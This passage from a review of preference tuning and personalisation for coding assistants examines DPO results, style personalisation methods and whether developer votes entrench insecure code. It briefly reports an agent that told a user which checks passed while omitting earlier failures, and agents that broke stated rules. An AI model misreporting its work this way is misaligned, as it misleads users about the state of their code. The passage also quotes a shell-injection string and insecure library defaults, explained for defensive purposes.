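Adding DPO lowered the number of simple solutions for five of the six models. Across all six, the total fell from 454 to 423 out of 3,000, a drop of about one percentage point. Nearly all passing programs were already simple after the supervised step, so the decline must come mainly from fewer programs passing, as the researchers also suspect.

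The six models lost almost as many problems when the preference pairs were about correctness as when they were about simplicity. Before any tuning, they solved 370 of the 3,000 problems in five attempts. DPO alone raised that to 419 and supervised training alone to 508, but adding DPO after supervised training lowered the total to 479. That is a loss of 29 problems, compared with 31 when the labels favored simple code. The loss is therefore more likely to come from the DPO step itself, as the falling probabilities of good programs would suggest, than from a tension between simplicity and correctness.

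Based on these results, Yin and colleagues recommend supervised training alone for qualities with a verifiable best answer, which they say include correctness, security and the absence of code smells. They recommend adding DPO for efficiency, complexity and brevity, because the preferred program in a pair may not be the best possible, and with DPO the model can still learn to produce a better one.

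The first recommendation fits the evidence well. Supervised training beat DPO on correctness for all six models. It also raised security scores from 70–77% to 84–90%, while DPO alone added at most 3.5 points.

The second is weaker. Adding DPO raised the efficient share of passing programs in five of six models, but fewer programs passed, so the total number of problems solved efficiently fell from 384 to 376. A developer who needs working code first gains little from that. The theory is also less reassuring than the word "exploration" suggests, because DPO moves probability from good programs to the output that was already most likely, which is an improvement only if that output is better.

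The researchers' remedy combines the two losses, multiplying the DPO loss by α and the supervised loss by 1 − α, where α is the model's typical probability per token for the program it is learning. Early on, that probability is low and the supervised loss dominates. The DPO loss gets more weight as the model becomes more confident. In their measurements, preferred programs became more likely throughout this training, as they do under supervised training. They report that the combined loss matches supervised training on the verifiable qualities and does at least as well as the two-step method on the others. Keeping some supervised loss on working programs seems sensible whatever the preference is about.

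All these labels came from tests and measuring tools, although the title refers to "human coding preferences". A tool that always labels the shorter program as preferred can't represent the preference of a developer who would rather read the longer one.

### Results for newer and larger models

Apart from the comparison of DPO and PPO, the experiments so far used models of at most 8 billion parameters, most of them released in 2023 and 2024. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports results for two versions of Gemma 4, a family of open models Google released in 2026. One version uses all of its 31 billion parameters for every token, and the other uses only about 4 billion of its 26 billion. In each training pair, both programs passed their tests, and the preferred one had fewer warnings from static checkers. The original and tuned models each made four attempts per problem, and the same program chose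 one attempt for grading without access to the hidden tests.

| Test | 31B, original | 31B, after DPO | 26B, original | 26B, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 94.0 | 85.5 | 86.4 | 90.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, early 2025 problems | 74.4 | 77.8 | 79.7 | 76.7 |
| Contests held after July 1, 2026 | 29.1 | 28.0 | 24.1 | 22.9 |
| DeepSWE, tasks in real projects | 15.5 | 13.8 | 10.2 | 10.5 |

HumanEval+ uses the HumanEval problems with many more tests. The larger model, 31B, lost 8.5 points on it, about 14 problems, which is well outside the 95% margin of 3.2 points. Every other drop in the table is within its margin. The 31B model also lost 6.6 points on HumanEval+ after supervised training on passing programs without warnings, and 5.7 points after reinforcement learning on a mix of tests and checker results. So most of the loss isn't specific to preference pairs.

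HumanEval dates from 2021, and its solutions are probably in the training data of newer models. Fine-tuning may have disrupted the 31B model's recall of memorized answers without making it worse at solving new problems. The decline could also reflect a ceiling effect, since a model that already solves 94% of a test can lose far more points than it can gain. The review can't separate these two effects. Either way, a decline on HumanEval alone is poor evidence that a current model has lost skill. Memorization could also have inflated some of the losses in the studies of smaller models, two of which rely heavily on HumanEval.

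Results on newer problems don't rule out the possibility that preference tuning lowers scores. The contest set has only 155 problems, and the margin of error for the 31B model is 6.3 points, so a real loss of three or four points could easily go unnoticed. On DeepSWE, which is closer to what developers ask of an agent, both models solve so few tasks that their scores have little room to fall.

DPO taught these models what the labels rewarded. Maintainability warnings fell from 19.2 to 15.1 per thousand lines in the 31B model's code and from 20.7 to 16.7 in the smaller model's. Scores from an LLM judge that rated readability and maintainability from 1 to 5 barely changed, rising 0.03 for the larger model and falling 0.08 for the smaller. Human raters scored the tuned models' code 0.02 points higher than the original models' code on the same kind of scale. The training reduced warnings without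 producing code that people found noticeably better. Similarly, CodeLlama's style score improved mainly when it was graded by the judge used in its training.

### What a test with conflicting preferences would need

For models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, there is fairly good evidence that adding DPO after supervised fine-tuning often lowers correctness. The loss averaged about one percentage point in Yin and colleagues' experiments and was eight points for one model in CodeUltraFeedback. The tuned models in both studies still mostly beat the untuned versions. There is good evidence of a fall below the starting model only for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. At 31 billion parameters, the only clear loss is on one old test, and none of these experiments involved the much larger models behind commercial assistants. Those models also undergo reinforcement learning on tests, in Qwen's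 case after preference tuning, which could restore the lost correctness.

None of these studies shows what happens when the labelers disagree. In theory, disagreement could limit any drop in coding scores. If all developers prefer one style, the DPO loss keeps falling as the model favors that style more strongly, so nothing in the loss itself stops the model from drifting further from its starting point. If 60% prefer few comments and 40% prefer many, the loss is lowest when the odds of few comments have grown about 58-fold, as calculated in the previous section. That is still a large change in style, but the loss rises if the model goes beyond it.

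This protection works only if the model learns the overall split in developers' preferences. Most pairs in a dataset occur once, with a single label, so a model can instead memorize which answer won each time. Weyssow and colleagues trained their model until it ranked every pair in its training data correctly. If developers' labels conflicted, a model trained that long would learn arbitrary differences between programs to fit them all, which could plausibly hurt its coding more than learning one consistent style.

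A clean experiment would start with pairs in which both programs pass a thorough set of tests and have similar security. Developers with known identities would label them, and some pairs would go to the same person twice, to separate stable preferences from inconsistency. The researchers would then train copies of one model on the same number of pairs in several ways:

- supervised training on the programs in the pairs, with no labels;
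- DPO on the labels of developers who like few comments;
- DPO on the labels of developers who like many comments;
- DPO on a mixture of both groups' labels;
- DPO on one group's labels with some of them flipped at random, so that they conflict as often as the mixed labels do.

If all four DPO versions scored lower than the supervised one by the same amount, the cause would be preference tuning itself. If the loss were larger only for the mixed and flipped versions, the cause would be contradictory labels of any kind. A larger loss for the mixed version than for the flipped one would suggest that disagreement between developers has a particular effect of its own. The versions should also be compared at the same distance from the starting model, since one that has barely changed has probably lost little of its coding ability.

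HumanEval is old, and it would also be too small for this. If two versions of a model disagree on 15% of problems, a single run on its 164 problems has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Reducing that to 2 points would take roughly 1,400 problems, all newer than the model's training data. The researchers would also have to repeat the training several times to make sure the result didn't come from one unlucky run.

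## Fitting an assistant to one developer or team

In the experiment just outlined, the copy trained only on the labels of developers who like few comments would already be a personalized assistant. That training puts the preference in the model's weights, but a preference can also go in a list of numbers that steers the output, a text file that the model reads, or rules that separate software enforces while the model works. A text file needs no training data, and a developer can read and correct it, but the model may fail to follow it.

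Developers seem to want personalized tools. *Bug Detective and Quality Coach* (Buono, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports on six workshops with 58 developers, 40 of them students. The participants pictured a good readability tool as a coach that adapts its advice to the person and leaves them in control. Buono and colleagues recount that Vitale and colleagues, who found so many contradictory readability ratings, also built personalized models from a few examples of one person's ratings, but these did worse than generic models.

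### Further training on a developer's code

Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2025), in *Why Personalizing Deep Learning-Based Code Completion Tools Matters*, trained coding preferences into a model's weights. They studied 136 frequent contributors to Apache and Spring, two organizations that maintain open-source Java projects. They hid parts of the methods each person had worked on and had models fill the gaps, training on the person's older code and testing on the newest. For each developer, they fine-tuned one copy of a model on that developer's code and another on the code of all the selected developers in the same organization.

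Tuning on the organization's code worked better than tuning on one person's code. With the smallest model, which has 60 million parameters, it significantly raised the number of correct completions for 64% of the developers and significantly lowered it for only one. With Code Llama 7B, tested on 20 developers, it significantly helped 55% and harmed none. Tuning on one person's code also helped, but most developers hadn't written enough. The study required at least 1,000 training examples per developer, and only 36 of Spring's contributors had that many.

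This is stronger evidence about the effect of the amount of data than about shared taste. The main measure counted a completion as correct only if it exactly matched what the developer had written, so a model could improve by learning the names of the organization's functions without learning anything about style. A current agent can often look up those names in the project's files, so this kind of tuning is probably less useful now than it was for these older models.

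Preferences in the weights are also hard to inspect. If the model has learned to leave out descriptions of functions, a team can't read that in the weights and finds out from the code it gets. Changing the preference means training again. Past code shows what someone wrote under the rules and deadlines of the time, which may not be what they want from an assistant now.

### Style as a list of numbers

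Keeping a separate model for every user is expensive. In *MPCODER*, Dai, Yao and colleagues (2024) avoided this by training one model that looks up a set of learned numbers for each user. Their data came from a teaching platform where students solve Java exercises. One dataset covered 50 students with an average of 115 programs each, and another covered 1,121 students with about 31 each.

An ordinary style checker identifies formatting habits in each program, such as where lines wrap, and the model learns to recognize these. It then learns further numbers for each student to capture what the checker misses, such as a preference for `i` over a descriptive name. When the model writes code, it combines its general prediction for the next word with a prediction based on the user's style:

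P(word) = g · P_style(word) + (1 − g) · P_general(word)

The model computes the weight g, between 0 and 1, at every step. Suppose the general prediction gives `i` a 20% probability as the name of a loop counter, and the style prediction gives it 90%. With g = 0.5, the combined probability is 55%.

People can't interpret these learned numbers, and a new user has none until the next round of training. *Style2Code* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by measuring 34 named features of a code sample, such as average name length, the share of comment lines and whether functions have descriptions. A developer could read these measurements and object to them. The model then writes code to match them, with no training for the individual user.

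The results are modest, though. On a similarity score based mostly on naming, Style2Code reached 0.196, below MPCODER at 0.214 and the general-purpose model Qwen at 0.222. Zhang and colleagues tested only Python and didn't measure whether the programs pass tests. They acknowledge that the 34 features may miss preferences about design. The list also treats error handling as style, so a sample without any could lead the model to leave it out where a program needs it.

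*Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to adjust a model's internal activity while it writes code. The method uses a few dozen examples to calculate a direction in that activity for each of three qualities: more comments, clearer names and simpler control flow. Adding a direction strengthens that quality, and the user can choose how strongly without retraining the model. But this requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial assistant usually don't have.

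The directions can interfere with each other. Asking for more comments, for example, may also change how the code is structured, so Gao and colleagues calculate directions at right angles to each other. Steering can also make code less correct. They cite earlier work on other behaviours in which the benefit grew in proportion to the strength of the steering, while the damage to other abilities grew with the square of the strength. If code follows the same pattern, lighter steering would do less damage relative to its benefit, because halving the strength would keep half of the benefit but only a quarter of the damage.

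### Instruction files and skills

The simplest way to give an assistant a preference is to write it down. Many coding agents read an instruction file, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, from the repository when a session starts. Anyone with access to the repository can read this file, and the version history shows who changed each line. A developer can also keep a personal instruction file. A skill is a similar document with reusable guidance for the agent.

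Models don't always follow the instructions in the file, because they have their own defaults. *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with instructions about style. Python programmers usually write `user_count` rather than `userCount`. When the instructions asked for `userCount`, most models, including CodeLlama and WizardCoder, complied less than 30% of the time. When one request combined five requirements, hardly any model produced correct code that met them all. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that certain prompts made code from five models slightly more readable or robust, but also less concise and sometimes less accurate.

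Those models are long out of date, and a current one could probably follow a naming rule with little trouble. In newer experiments, agents still often break written rules, though mostly rules about how to work and what to deliver. Zhong and colleagues found that extra instructions can also make an assistant solve fewer tasks.

### Rules learned from corrections

In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined two months of one person's sessions with coding agents and found 142 cases in which an agent's behaviour conflicted with a correction from the user. They turned some of these into 19 test tasks with 29 checks on cleanup, working habits and style. The task descriptions left out the user's preferences, so an agent had to get them from elsewhere. The table gives the averages for six models.

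| What the agent had to go on | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| All the user's rules, as text | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules, with checks on the agent's behaviour | 70.1% |

Picking out the relevant rules didn't help, so the length of the list wasn't why agents failed. Some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it. Checking helped more, but the difference between 54% and 70% is fewer than five of the 29 checks, and all the preferences came from one person.

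TellOnce automates the approach in the last row. When a user corrects the agent, a language model decides whether the correction should outlast the current task, where it applies and what exceptions it has. It then compares the new rule with the stored rules and revises or replaces them where necessary. If a program can test the rule, TellOnce prepares the test. Otherwise, it may use a language model to judge compliance, or just give the agent the rule as guidance. During later tasks, it can block an action that breaks a rule or return the agent's answer for revision. The user's current instructions override stored rules.

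In the main experiments, simulated users corrected agents during some tasks, and the researchers then tested the agents on new tasks without corrections. On ClawArena, a benchmark that tests how well agents keep up with changing information, GPT-5.6 Sol broke at least one preference in 55.5% of rounds when it had the relevant rules as text. With TellOnce's checks, the rate fell to 39.2%. Across three models and two benchmarks, task scores with TellOnce stayed within about 1.6 points of the best alternative.

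But neither benchmark in those experiments is mainly about programming, and one is about planning trips. The researchers also ran TellOnce on coding tasks from SWE-Together, with feedback about completing the task rather than about taste. After learning from 60 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68.2 on new ones, compared with 62.8 without the stored rules, while GPT-5.6 Luna gained only 0.6 points. That result is useful, but it doesn't show that developers liked the code better.

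The hardest step is working out how broadly a correction should apply. "Leave out the comments" may apply to one function, one project or everything the developer writes. If TellOnce applies a correction too broadly, it will enforce the mistake in every later project, more reliably than a text file would. It can also remember a preference for insecure code. The rules are at least readable, so a user who notices the problem can find its cause.

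### Skills distilled from past sessions

Developers may reveal preferences without stating a rule, so Huang, Du and Lan (2026), in *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?*, extracted a skill for each developer from entire past sessions. They started with SWE-chat, a collection of 8,866 real coding-agent sessions in public repositories. Because they needed to rerun the tasks, they dropped sessions whose projects they couldn't reconstruct or in which the agent hadn't made real changes to code. These and other exclusions left 206 sessions from 13 developers. The researchers used about 80% of each developer's sessions to write the skill and kept the rest for testing.

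A simple program first drafted the skill from patterns in the developer's messages, such as how they gave feedback and whether they asked for tests. A language model then compared the draft with the sessions, removed rules supported by fewer than two sessions, and added recurring preferences the program had missed. Two doctoral students later checked 91 claims from ten such skills against the sessions and found at least weak support for about 87% of them.

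For the test, an agent received the skill and the developer's original first message. Another language model played the developer, using a summary of what the real developer had asked for, and pointed out whatever the agent had missed, for up to six turns. Claude Opus 5.5 then scored the result from 0 to 100. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random splits of the sessions, for a total of 210 replays per condition. In the main comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol at its low effort setting both wrote the skills and did the coding.

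| Skill given to the agent | Average score | Replays better than with no skill | Replays worse than with no skill | Replays where the simulated developer asked for more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.27 | – | – | 24.8% |
| The developer's own | 67.64 | 51.9% | 40.5% | 31.0% |
| Another developer's | 67.75 | 51.0% | 38.6% | 27.6% |
| Pooled from all 13 developers | 68.38 | 55.7% | 36.7% | 30.0% |

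Only the pooled skill's gain over no skill was statistically significant (p = 0.003). The p-value for the developer's own skill was 0.084. The paper gives no p-value for the gain from another developer's skill and doesn't mark it as significant. The pooled and personal skills differ by only 0.74 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.392), so these results don't show that the pooled skill is better. The difference between a developer's own skill and someone else's is even smaller (p = 0.838).

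The pooled skill also scored almost the same when the researchers rebuilt it without any of the developer's own sessions (68.37, compared with 68.38). It helped 11 of the 13 developers on average, compared with 6 for the personal skills.

Other people's skills probably worked so well because every kind of skill made the agent more thorough. The agent reported a successful check of its work in 43% of runs with no skill, 59% with the developer's own, 54% with another developer's and 57% with the pooled one. With the developer's own skill, this extra work meant the agent used 35% more tokens and took 16% longer. The simulated developer also had to ask for more in a larger share of replays, so the skills didn't save anyone from repeating themselves.

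### When a developer's own skill did help

Personal skills did better when the developer had often done similar work. For one of the five splits, Huang and colleagues counted how many of the sessions used to build the skill were related to each test task.

| | No related sessions | 1–2 related | 3–5 related | 6 or more related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of test tasks | 3 | 16 | 11 | 12 |
| Own skill compared with none | −6.33 | 0.00 | +0.10 | +10.17 |
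| Own compared with another developer's | +15.00 | −1.38 | +0.20 | +8.92 |
| Own compared with pooled | −8.00 | −3.81 | −7.20 | +5.67 |

The last column is the best evidence for personalization in the study, since another developer's skill added only about one point on those tasks. But it covers just 12 tasks from one split, and the paper gives no margin of error. It's also unclear whether the skills helped by capturing the developer's preferences or what the work requires, since someone who has done the same kind of work six times has shown the model both. The model had instructions to leave task content out of the skills, but some may have got in anyway.

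The researchers also compared personal skills with no skill across eight combinations, formed from two models that wrote the skills and four settings for the agents that used them. The personal skill scored higher in six, with an average gain of 0.9 points. One gain was statistically significant, but even if the skills had no effect, eight independent tests would produce at least one significant result about a third of the time.

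The scores in the same experiments seem noisy. The choice of model to write the skills should not affect an agent working without one, yet GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort scored 68.59 without a skill in one set of runs and 63.14 in the other. This gap may come from chance or from some change in the setup, but it is larger than any average effect of a skill in the study.

### What the score leaves out

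The experiment barely measured whether the code suited the developer's taste, so it can't show that personal preferences hardly matter for coding assistants. The score mainly measures whether the task was completed. The judge also considered whether changes were minimal, maintainable and consistent with the project, but it had no information about what the developer liked.

The simulated developer didn't know the real developer's style preferences either, because the prompt for writing its summary said to leave out "personal style preferences". Suppose a real developer had complained about comments in five earlier sessions, and the skill therefore told the agent not to write them. The simulated developer wouldn't notice if the agent obeyed, and the score would probably be much the same if the agent ignored the skill and commented every line.

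The study is fair evidence that general advice helps agents finish tasks about as well as personal advice does. To find out whether personal skills also produce code that developers prefer, researchers would have to ask the developers. Each developer could compare two working answers to their own request, one written with their skill and one with somebody else's, without knowing which is which. If developers chose the answer written with their own skill 60% of the time, about 200 comparisons (roughly 15 from each of 13 people) would usually be enough to detect that preference.

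### Personal requirements that a program can check

*PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) penalizes agents that ignore the user. Each task comes from one of five existing benchmarks and has an invented user with specific demands. For example, a student needs the fix explained, while a shop owner can't install software and wants a way to undo the change. The agent learns of these demands during the conversation. To pass, it must satisfy the original tests and every demand the user adds.

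On the public set of 100 tasks, GPT-6 Astra had the best result, 48%, at its maximum effort setting. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 42% and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 40%. But most runs that failed the combined test had failed the original task. Of 1,962 runs by various models with complete grades for both parts, 1,267 failed overall, and 1,088 of those failed the original tests. The other 179 produced working software but didn't satisfy the user, which is about one in five of the runs with working software.

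Task selection also made the benchmark harder. Wang and colleagues looked for tasks that GPT-6 Luna could solve in their original form but not once they added the user. When they later ran Luna on the public set, it passed 45% of tasks without the added user and 19% with one. If the screening had been strict and Luna always behaved the same way, those figures would have been 100% and 0%. Part of the remaining 26-point gap probably comes from choosing tasks that Luna happened to fail with the user present. The gap is therefore weak evidence of how much personal demands would hurt performance on ordinary tasks.

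Telling Luna all the user's demands at the start raised its score by only one point, so learning of them too late wasn't why it failed. Some of its failures were failures to keep track of the work. In one task, Luna gave a shop owner a change and a script to undo it, but none of Luna's changes remained in the project after it tested the script. In another, it told a first-time contributor which checks had passed but left out earlier ones that had failed.

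A real user could reasonably make these demands, but few of them are matters of taste. Permissions and instructions for undoing a change depend on the user's circumstances. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent can adapt to a described user, but not whether it can learn that one developer finds comments patronising. Wang and colleagues treat a pass as a proxy that still needs to be checked against real people's satisfaction.

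### A terse developer joins a documented repository

Personal preferences can also conflict with a project's rules. Suppose a developer keeps a personal instruction file that says "Keep code short. No comments." They join a repository whose own file requires a description at the top of every public function, and an automatic check rejects code without one. They then ask for the password-reset function from the first section. The assistant could write:

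```python
def reset_link(user):
    """Return a link that lets the user choose a new password."""
    token = secrets.token_hex(16)
    save_reset(user, token, hours=1)
    return f"{BASE_URL}/reset?token={token}"
```

The one-line description satisfies the repository's rule. That rule doesn't require comments inside functions, so the assistant can follow the developer's preference and leave them out. The assistant keeps the secure generator, since neither file covers how to create tokens. Much of the apparent conflict disappears once the assistant checks what each rule covers.

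Some conflict between the developer's preferences and the repository's rules may remain. If the repository requires each function to include a full paragraph describing its arguments and errors, the developer can't have a short function there. The assistant should follow the repository's rules for code that goes into the shared project, because colleagues will have to read and maintain it. It should still follow the developer's preferences for the length of its chat messages and for throwaway scripts that nobody else will see. If the developer says "skip the description for now", the assistant can leave it out of a draft and mention that the repository's check will reject the function later.

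How easily an assistant can resolve a conflict between a developer's preferences and a repository's conventions depends on where the preferences are stored. If they are in text files, the conflict is visible, and a simple order of priority settles most cases. A model tuned on the developer's old code may keep writing undocumented functions because nothing in its weights ties that habit to other projects. If the developer never writes function descriptions but every function in the repository has one, averaging the two style vectors produces descriptions on half the functions, which suits nobody.

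Assistants can apply rules learned from corrections too broadly. An assistant might save "no comments" from a hobby project as a general rule and then remove documentation that the developer's next team needs. Or a developer might pass on a reviewer's request for a description, and the assistant might then add descriptions to that developer's private scripts for years. Storing each rule with the project it came from would prevent many of these mistakes, as long as the assistant asks before applying the rule elsewhere.

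### Developer, team or repository?

A developer has their own preferences, but their code also belongs to a team and a repository. An assistant could learn preferences for any of the three.

Adapting an assistant to individual preferences makes most sense for things that mainly affect one person, such as how much the assistant explains and how often it asks before acting. Getting enough reliable evidence of those preferences is difficult. The skills in the study by Huang and colleagues came from an average of about 13 sessions per developer. The assistant may also mistake a passing mood for a lasting preference. Letting people state or approve their preferences is safer than inferring them silently. Huang and colleagues add that nobody should use inferred profiles for employee surveillance or performance evaluation, which is a risk if an employer can read them.

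A team produces more data than one developer, and its members may have come to prefer similar code, as perhaps happened with the ten colleagues studied by Sergeyuk et al. But training on a team's pooled choices can still impose a slim majority's style on everyone. Unlike thousands of anonymous raters, a team's members can discuss their disagreements and write down a compromise.

For code that other people will maintain, it is usually best to fit the assistant to the repository. A repository's rules apply to everyone who contributes, including strangers in an open-source project, and they remain when people leave. They can also reflect differences between projects that a team-wide preference would miss. For example, a team that maintains both a payment service and a set of internal scripts may want much more error handling in the payment service. A new repository has no conventions yet, so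 the assistant has to start from the team's preferences or a shared default.

This recommendation rests more on reasoning than on experiments. Giagnorio and colleagues compared individuals with whole organizations, and Apache's code in that study came from more than a thousand repositories. Huang and colleagues compared individuals with a pool of 13 developers, not with a team or a repository. A direct test would be to give the same agent a personal, team or repository file, then have both the author and a later maintainer judge the code.

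Existing code can also be a poor guide to what its maintainers want. Old repositories contain hurried fixes and styles that the team gave up years ago, and an assistant that copies the nearest file will repeat them. The team can correct this with an instruction file that identifies which parts of the project new code should resemble and which parts the team is trying to replace.

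## Whether majority preferences can entrench insecure code

An assistant that copies the nearest file can copy its vulnerabilities along with its outdated style. If developers accept the result, their choices may then train later assistants to write more code like it. The worry that majority taste will make software less secure over time combines four claims:

1. People who compare two pieces of code often miss vulnerabilities.
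2. Insecure code is often shorter or more convenient, so it wins on other grounds.
3. Training on everyone's pooled choices turns a small majority into a near-universal habit.
4. The insecure code that results becomes an example for later assistants and shapes what later raters consider normal.

Good evidence shows that people miss vulnerabilities and that coding agents copy them, but the evidence that insecure code is more convenient is mixed. The mathematics of amplification is sound, but nobody seems to have tested whether training on developers' choices makes an assistant's code less secure. The claim about later raters has hardly any direct support.

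### Developers often see no difference in security

*Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on what raters notice. The researchers built CodePrefBench, a set of 1,364 pairs of programs, and had 18 developers judge them, with three judging each pair. In 207 of the pairs, one program had a vulnerability that a static checker had flagged, and the other was GPT-4o's repair, which passed the same check. The researchers removed the comments and asked the developers which program was more secure.

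The majority verdict of the three developers counted as one answer, and a tie earned half a point. Developers scored 84.9% on correctness but only 59.7% on security, not far above the 50% they would have got by calling every pair equal.

| What developers judged | Right | Tied | Wrong | Score with ties as half | Right, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 498 | 124 | 38 | 84.9% | 93% |
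| Speed | 245 | 37 | 70 | 74.9% | 78% |
| Security | 47 | 153 | 7 | 59.7% | 87% |

The low security score comes almost entirely from ties. Developers called 73.9% of the security pairs equal, so they mostly failed to see the vulnerability. But they rarely preferred the vulnerable program. When they did choose, they picked the secure one about 87% of the time, which made them more accurate on security than on speed. They chose in only 54 pairs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 76% to 94%.

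A vulnerability can look harmless. In one of the seven wrong verdicts, all three developers preferred the less secure of two programs that ran the system command `ps` to look up a process by its number. The program they preferred used Python's `os.popen`, which passes the whole command to a shell, so an attacker who supplies `$(rm -rf *)` instead of a number can delete files. The other used `subprocess.run`, which treats the same input as plain text.

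The developers didn't seem to realize how much they were missing, since none reported low confidence in their security judgements. They spent about nine minutes on each pair, compared with a few seconds for a typical vote in Copilot Arena.

Some of the ties may have been reasonable, though. A static checker flags risky patterns, but whether an attacker can exploit one often depends on where the input comes from, which a short program may not show. Removing the comments also took away clues that raters would often have in practice, such as the note about the secure generator in the long password-reset function. So the 73.9% probably overstates how often developers would miss a flaw that matters, at least when someone asks them to look for one.

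Several language models of the time did far better than the developers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 98.1%, Llama 3.1 405B 99.0% and Mistral Large 2 99.5%. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only 71.3%, mainly because it rated many pairs as equal.

Later work, including Themis, has mostly tested models rather than people. The 2024 result, which comes from 18 people, is still the clearest measurement for developers.

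### What happens to the ties

When raters have no "equal" button, as in Copilot Arena, those who see no difference in security will choose based on some other quality.

Suppose a lab forced a choice on all 207 security pairs, and developers settled the 153 ties by style. The vulnerable program already has seven wins, so it would need at least 97 of the ties, or about 63%, to win more than half of all the pairs.

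If 70% of developers prefer the shorter program, the vulnerable program would have to be the shorter one in about 83% of the ties to win 63% of them. If only 60% prefer the shorter program, the vulnerable one could not win 63% even if it were always shorter.

But Liu and colleagues had told these developers to judge security, and developers get no such instruction when they choose a completion. Suppose ordinary raters formed a view on security in 10% of pairs instead of 26%, and those views were right just as often. The vulnerable program would need only 54% of the ties. If raters never thought about security, it would need just over half, so any slight advantage in style would be enough.

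An overall majority preference for secure code can also hide majority preferences for insecure code in particular tasks. If the safe way to do one task always takes ten more lines, the insecure version might win most comparisons for that task. A reward model that can distinguish that task from others would learn to reward the insecure version there.

Pooled training would then amplify the result. If developers chose the vulnerable program in 70% of the ties, it would win 55% of all pairs. In the earlier example, an option with a 55% majority made up 88% of the assistant's answers after training.

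However, training would mostly amplify the quality that raters noticed. An assistant that learns to write short code will still use a secure random generator if that takes no extra lines. Majority preferences should therefore do the most damage where security makes code longer or harder to use.

### Is insecure code more convenient?

Sometimes the insecure version is the default. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent running Kimi-K3 that had to rewrite the part of a Java program that imports archives. The agent read each file in the archive with `new Yaml().load(text)`, the plainest way to call that library. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because the default loader lets an uploaded file specify which program classes to create. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's `SafeConstructor`, which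 needs a slightly longer call, and passed all the tests.

Other protections take much more code. Wu and colleagues based their tasks on real vulnerabilities whose fixes involved a median of 18 lines. However, they deliberately favoured vulnerabilities with large fixes, and a fix can change lines without making the program longer.

Secure and insecure versions of the same code are often equally long. Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, grouped similar code from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. In all ten groups they examined that contained both secure and insecure code, the versions differed only in the settings they passed to the same function. In one, the insecure answer specified the encryption mode `AES/ECB` and the secure one specified `AES/CFB`. Because the researchers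 grouped only similar code, they were unlikely to find larger differences. A rater who prefers short code would have to choose between versions of equal length by chance or by some other quality.

So convenience favours insecure code for some types of vulnerability and makes no difference for others. No study seems to have measured how often the vulnerable program in a preference pair is shorter, although anyone with the CodePrefBench data could do so.

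### Votes on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is close to a natural test of majority preference because its users vote answers up or down. Fischer and colleagues labelled 1,429 answers about Java security, posted between 2008 and 2017, and found 644 of them (45%) insecure. The share was also 45% among answers that the asker had accepted.

Votes didn't favour insecure code, but they didn't help people avoid it either. Insecure answers had a higher mean score than secure ones (14 versus 5), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.97). The test compares ranks, so a few very popular answers can raise the mean without changing the test result much. A typical insecure answer scored no higher than a typical secure one.

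The exception was random number generation, where most insecure answers make the same mistake as the short password-reset function. Insecure answers had a mean score of 21 and secure ones 1 (p = 0.04). But this category has only about 30 answers, and the insecure ones were on pages with about 55 times as many views. Pages with more readers get more votes, so the gap may be due more to which questions were popular than to which answers people liked. Comparing secure and insecure answers to the same question would be a fairer test.

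Fischer and colleagues think that insecure answers attract votes because they are simple and solve the immediate problem. Their example is code that makes a program accept any security certificate, which removes a connection error by switching off the check that caused it. The largest group of insecure answers contained 32 copies of code like this. Thirteen were accepted answers, and 25 had no warning from the author or a commenter. Their explanation seems right for this case, but the researchers didn't measure simplicity. Among all answers about secure connections, 70% were insecure, and the difference in scores between secure and insecure answers could easily be chance (p = 0.24).

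Some votes were also reasonable when people cast them. Several insecure answers from 2008 and 2009 used methods that researchers didn't show to be broken until 2011 and 2012. Old votes and preference labels don't expire, so a lab that keeps training on them may keep rewarding code that is no longer acceptable.

An earlier study, *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), offers some reassurance. It found that the insecure code developers had copied into Android apps tended to come from answers with low scores. The low scores were at least a weak warning against the code, but developers copied it anyway. Fischer and colleagues put the number of affected apps at 196,403.

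### Developers who weren't asked for security

Experiments on password storage suggest why security so rarely affects a choice. A website should store passwords as hashes, scrambled values that an attacker can't easily reverse, rather than as readable text. In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017) gave 20 computer science students up to a working day to program the registration page of a social network. They told half the students to store passwords securely and didn't mention security to the others.

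None of the ten students without the instruction protected the passwords at all. Of the students who had the instruction, seven stored the passwords with some protection, and four of those seven followed good practice. Lack of knowledge was only part of the reason. In a pilot, some students finished the task, saw questions about password security in the follow-up survey, and went back to add protection.

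Students might take a laboratory task less seriously than a paid job. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, therefore posed as a start-up and hired 43 freelance developers to do similar work. They excluded one who suspected a study. Of the rest, 13 of the 21 told to store passwords securely did so in their first submission, compared with 4 of the 21 who were not.

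Those counts include weak protection, such as the outdated hash function MD5. Only five first submissions in the instructed group and two in the other would meet the earlier student study's standard for good practice. Eight freelancers used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. One of them said it was "very tough to decrypt". Someone who believes that would probably mislabel a preference pair, even after being told to look for security problems.

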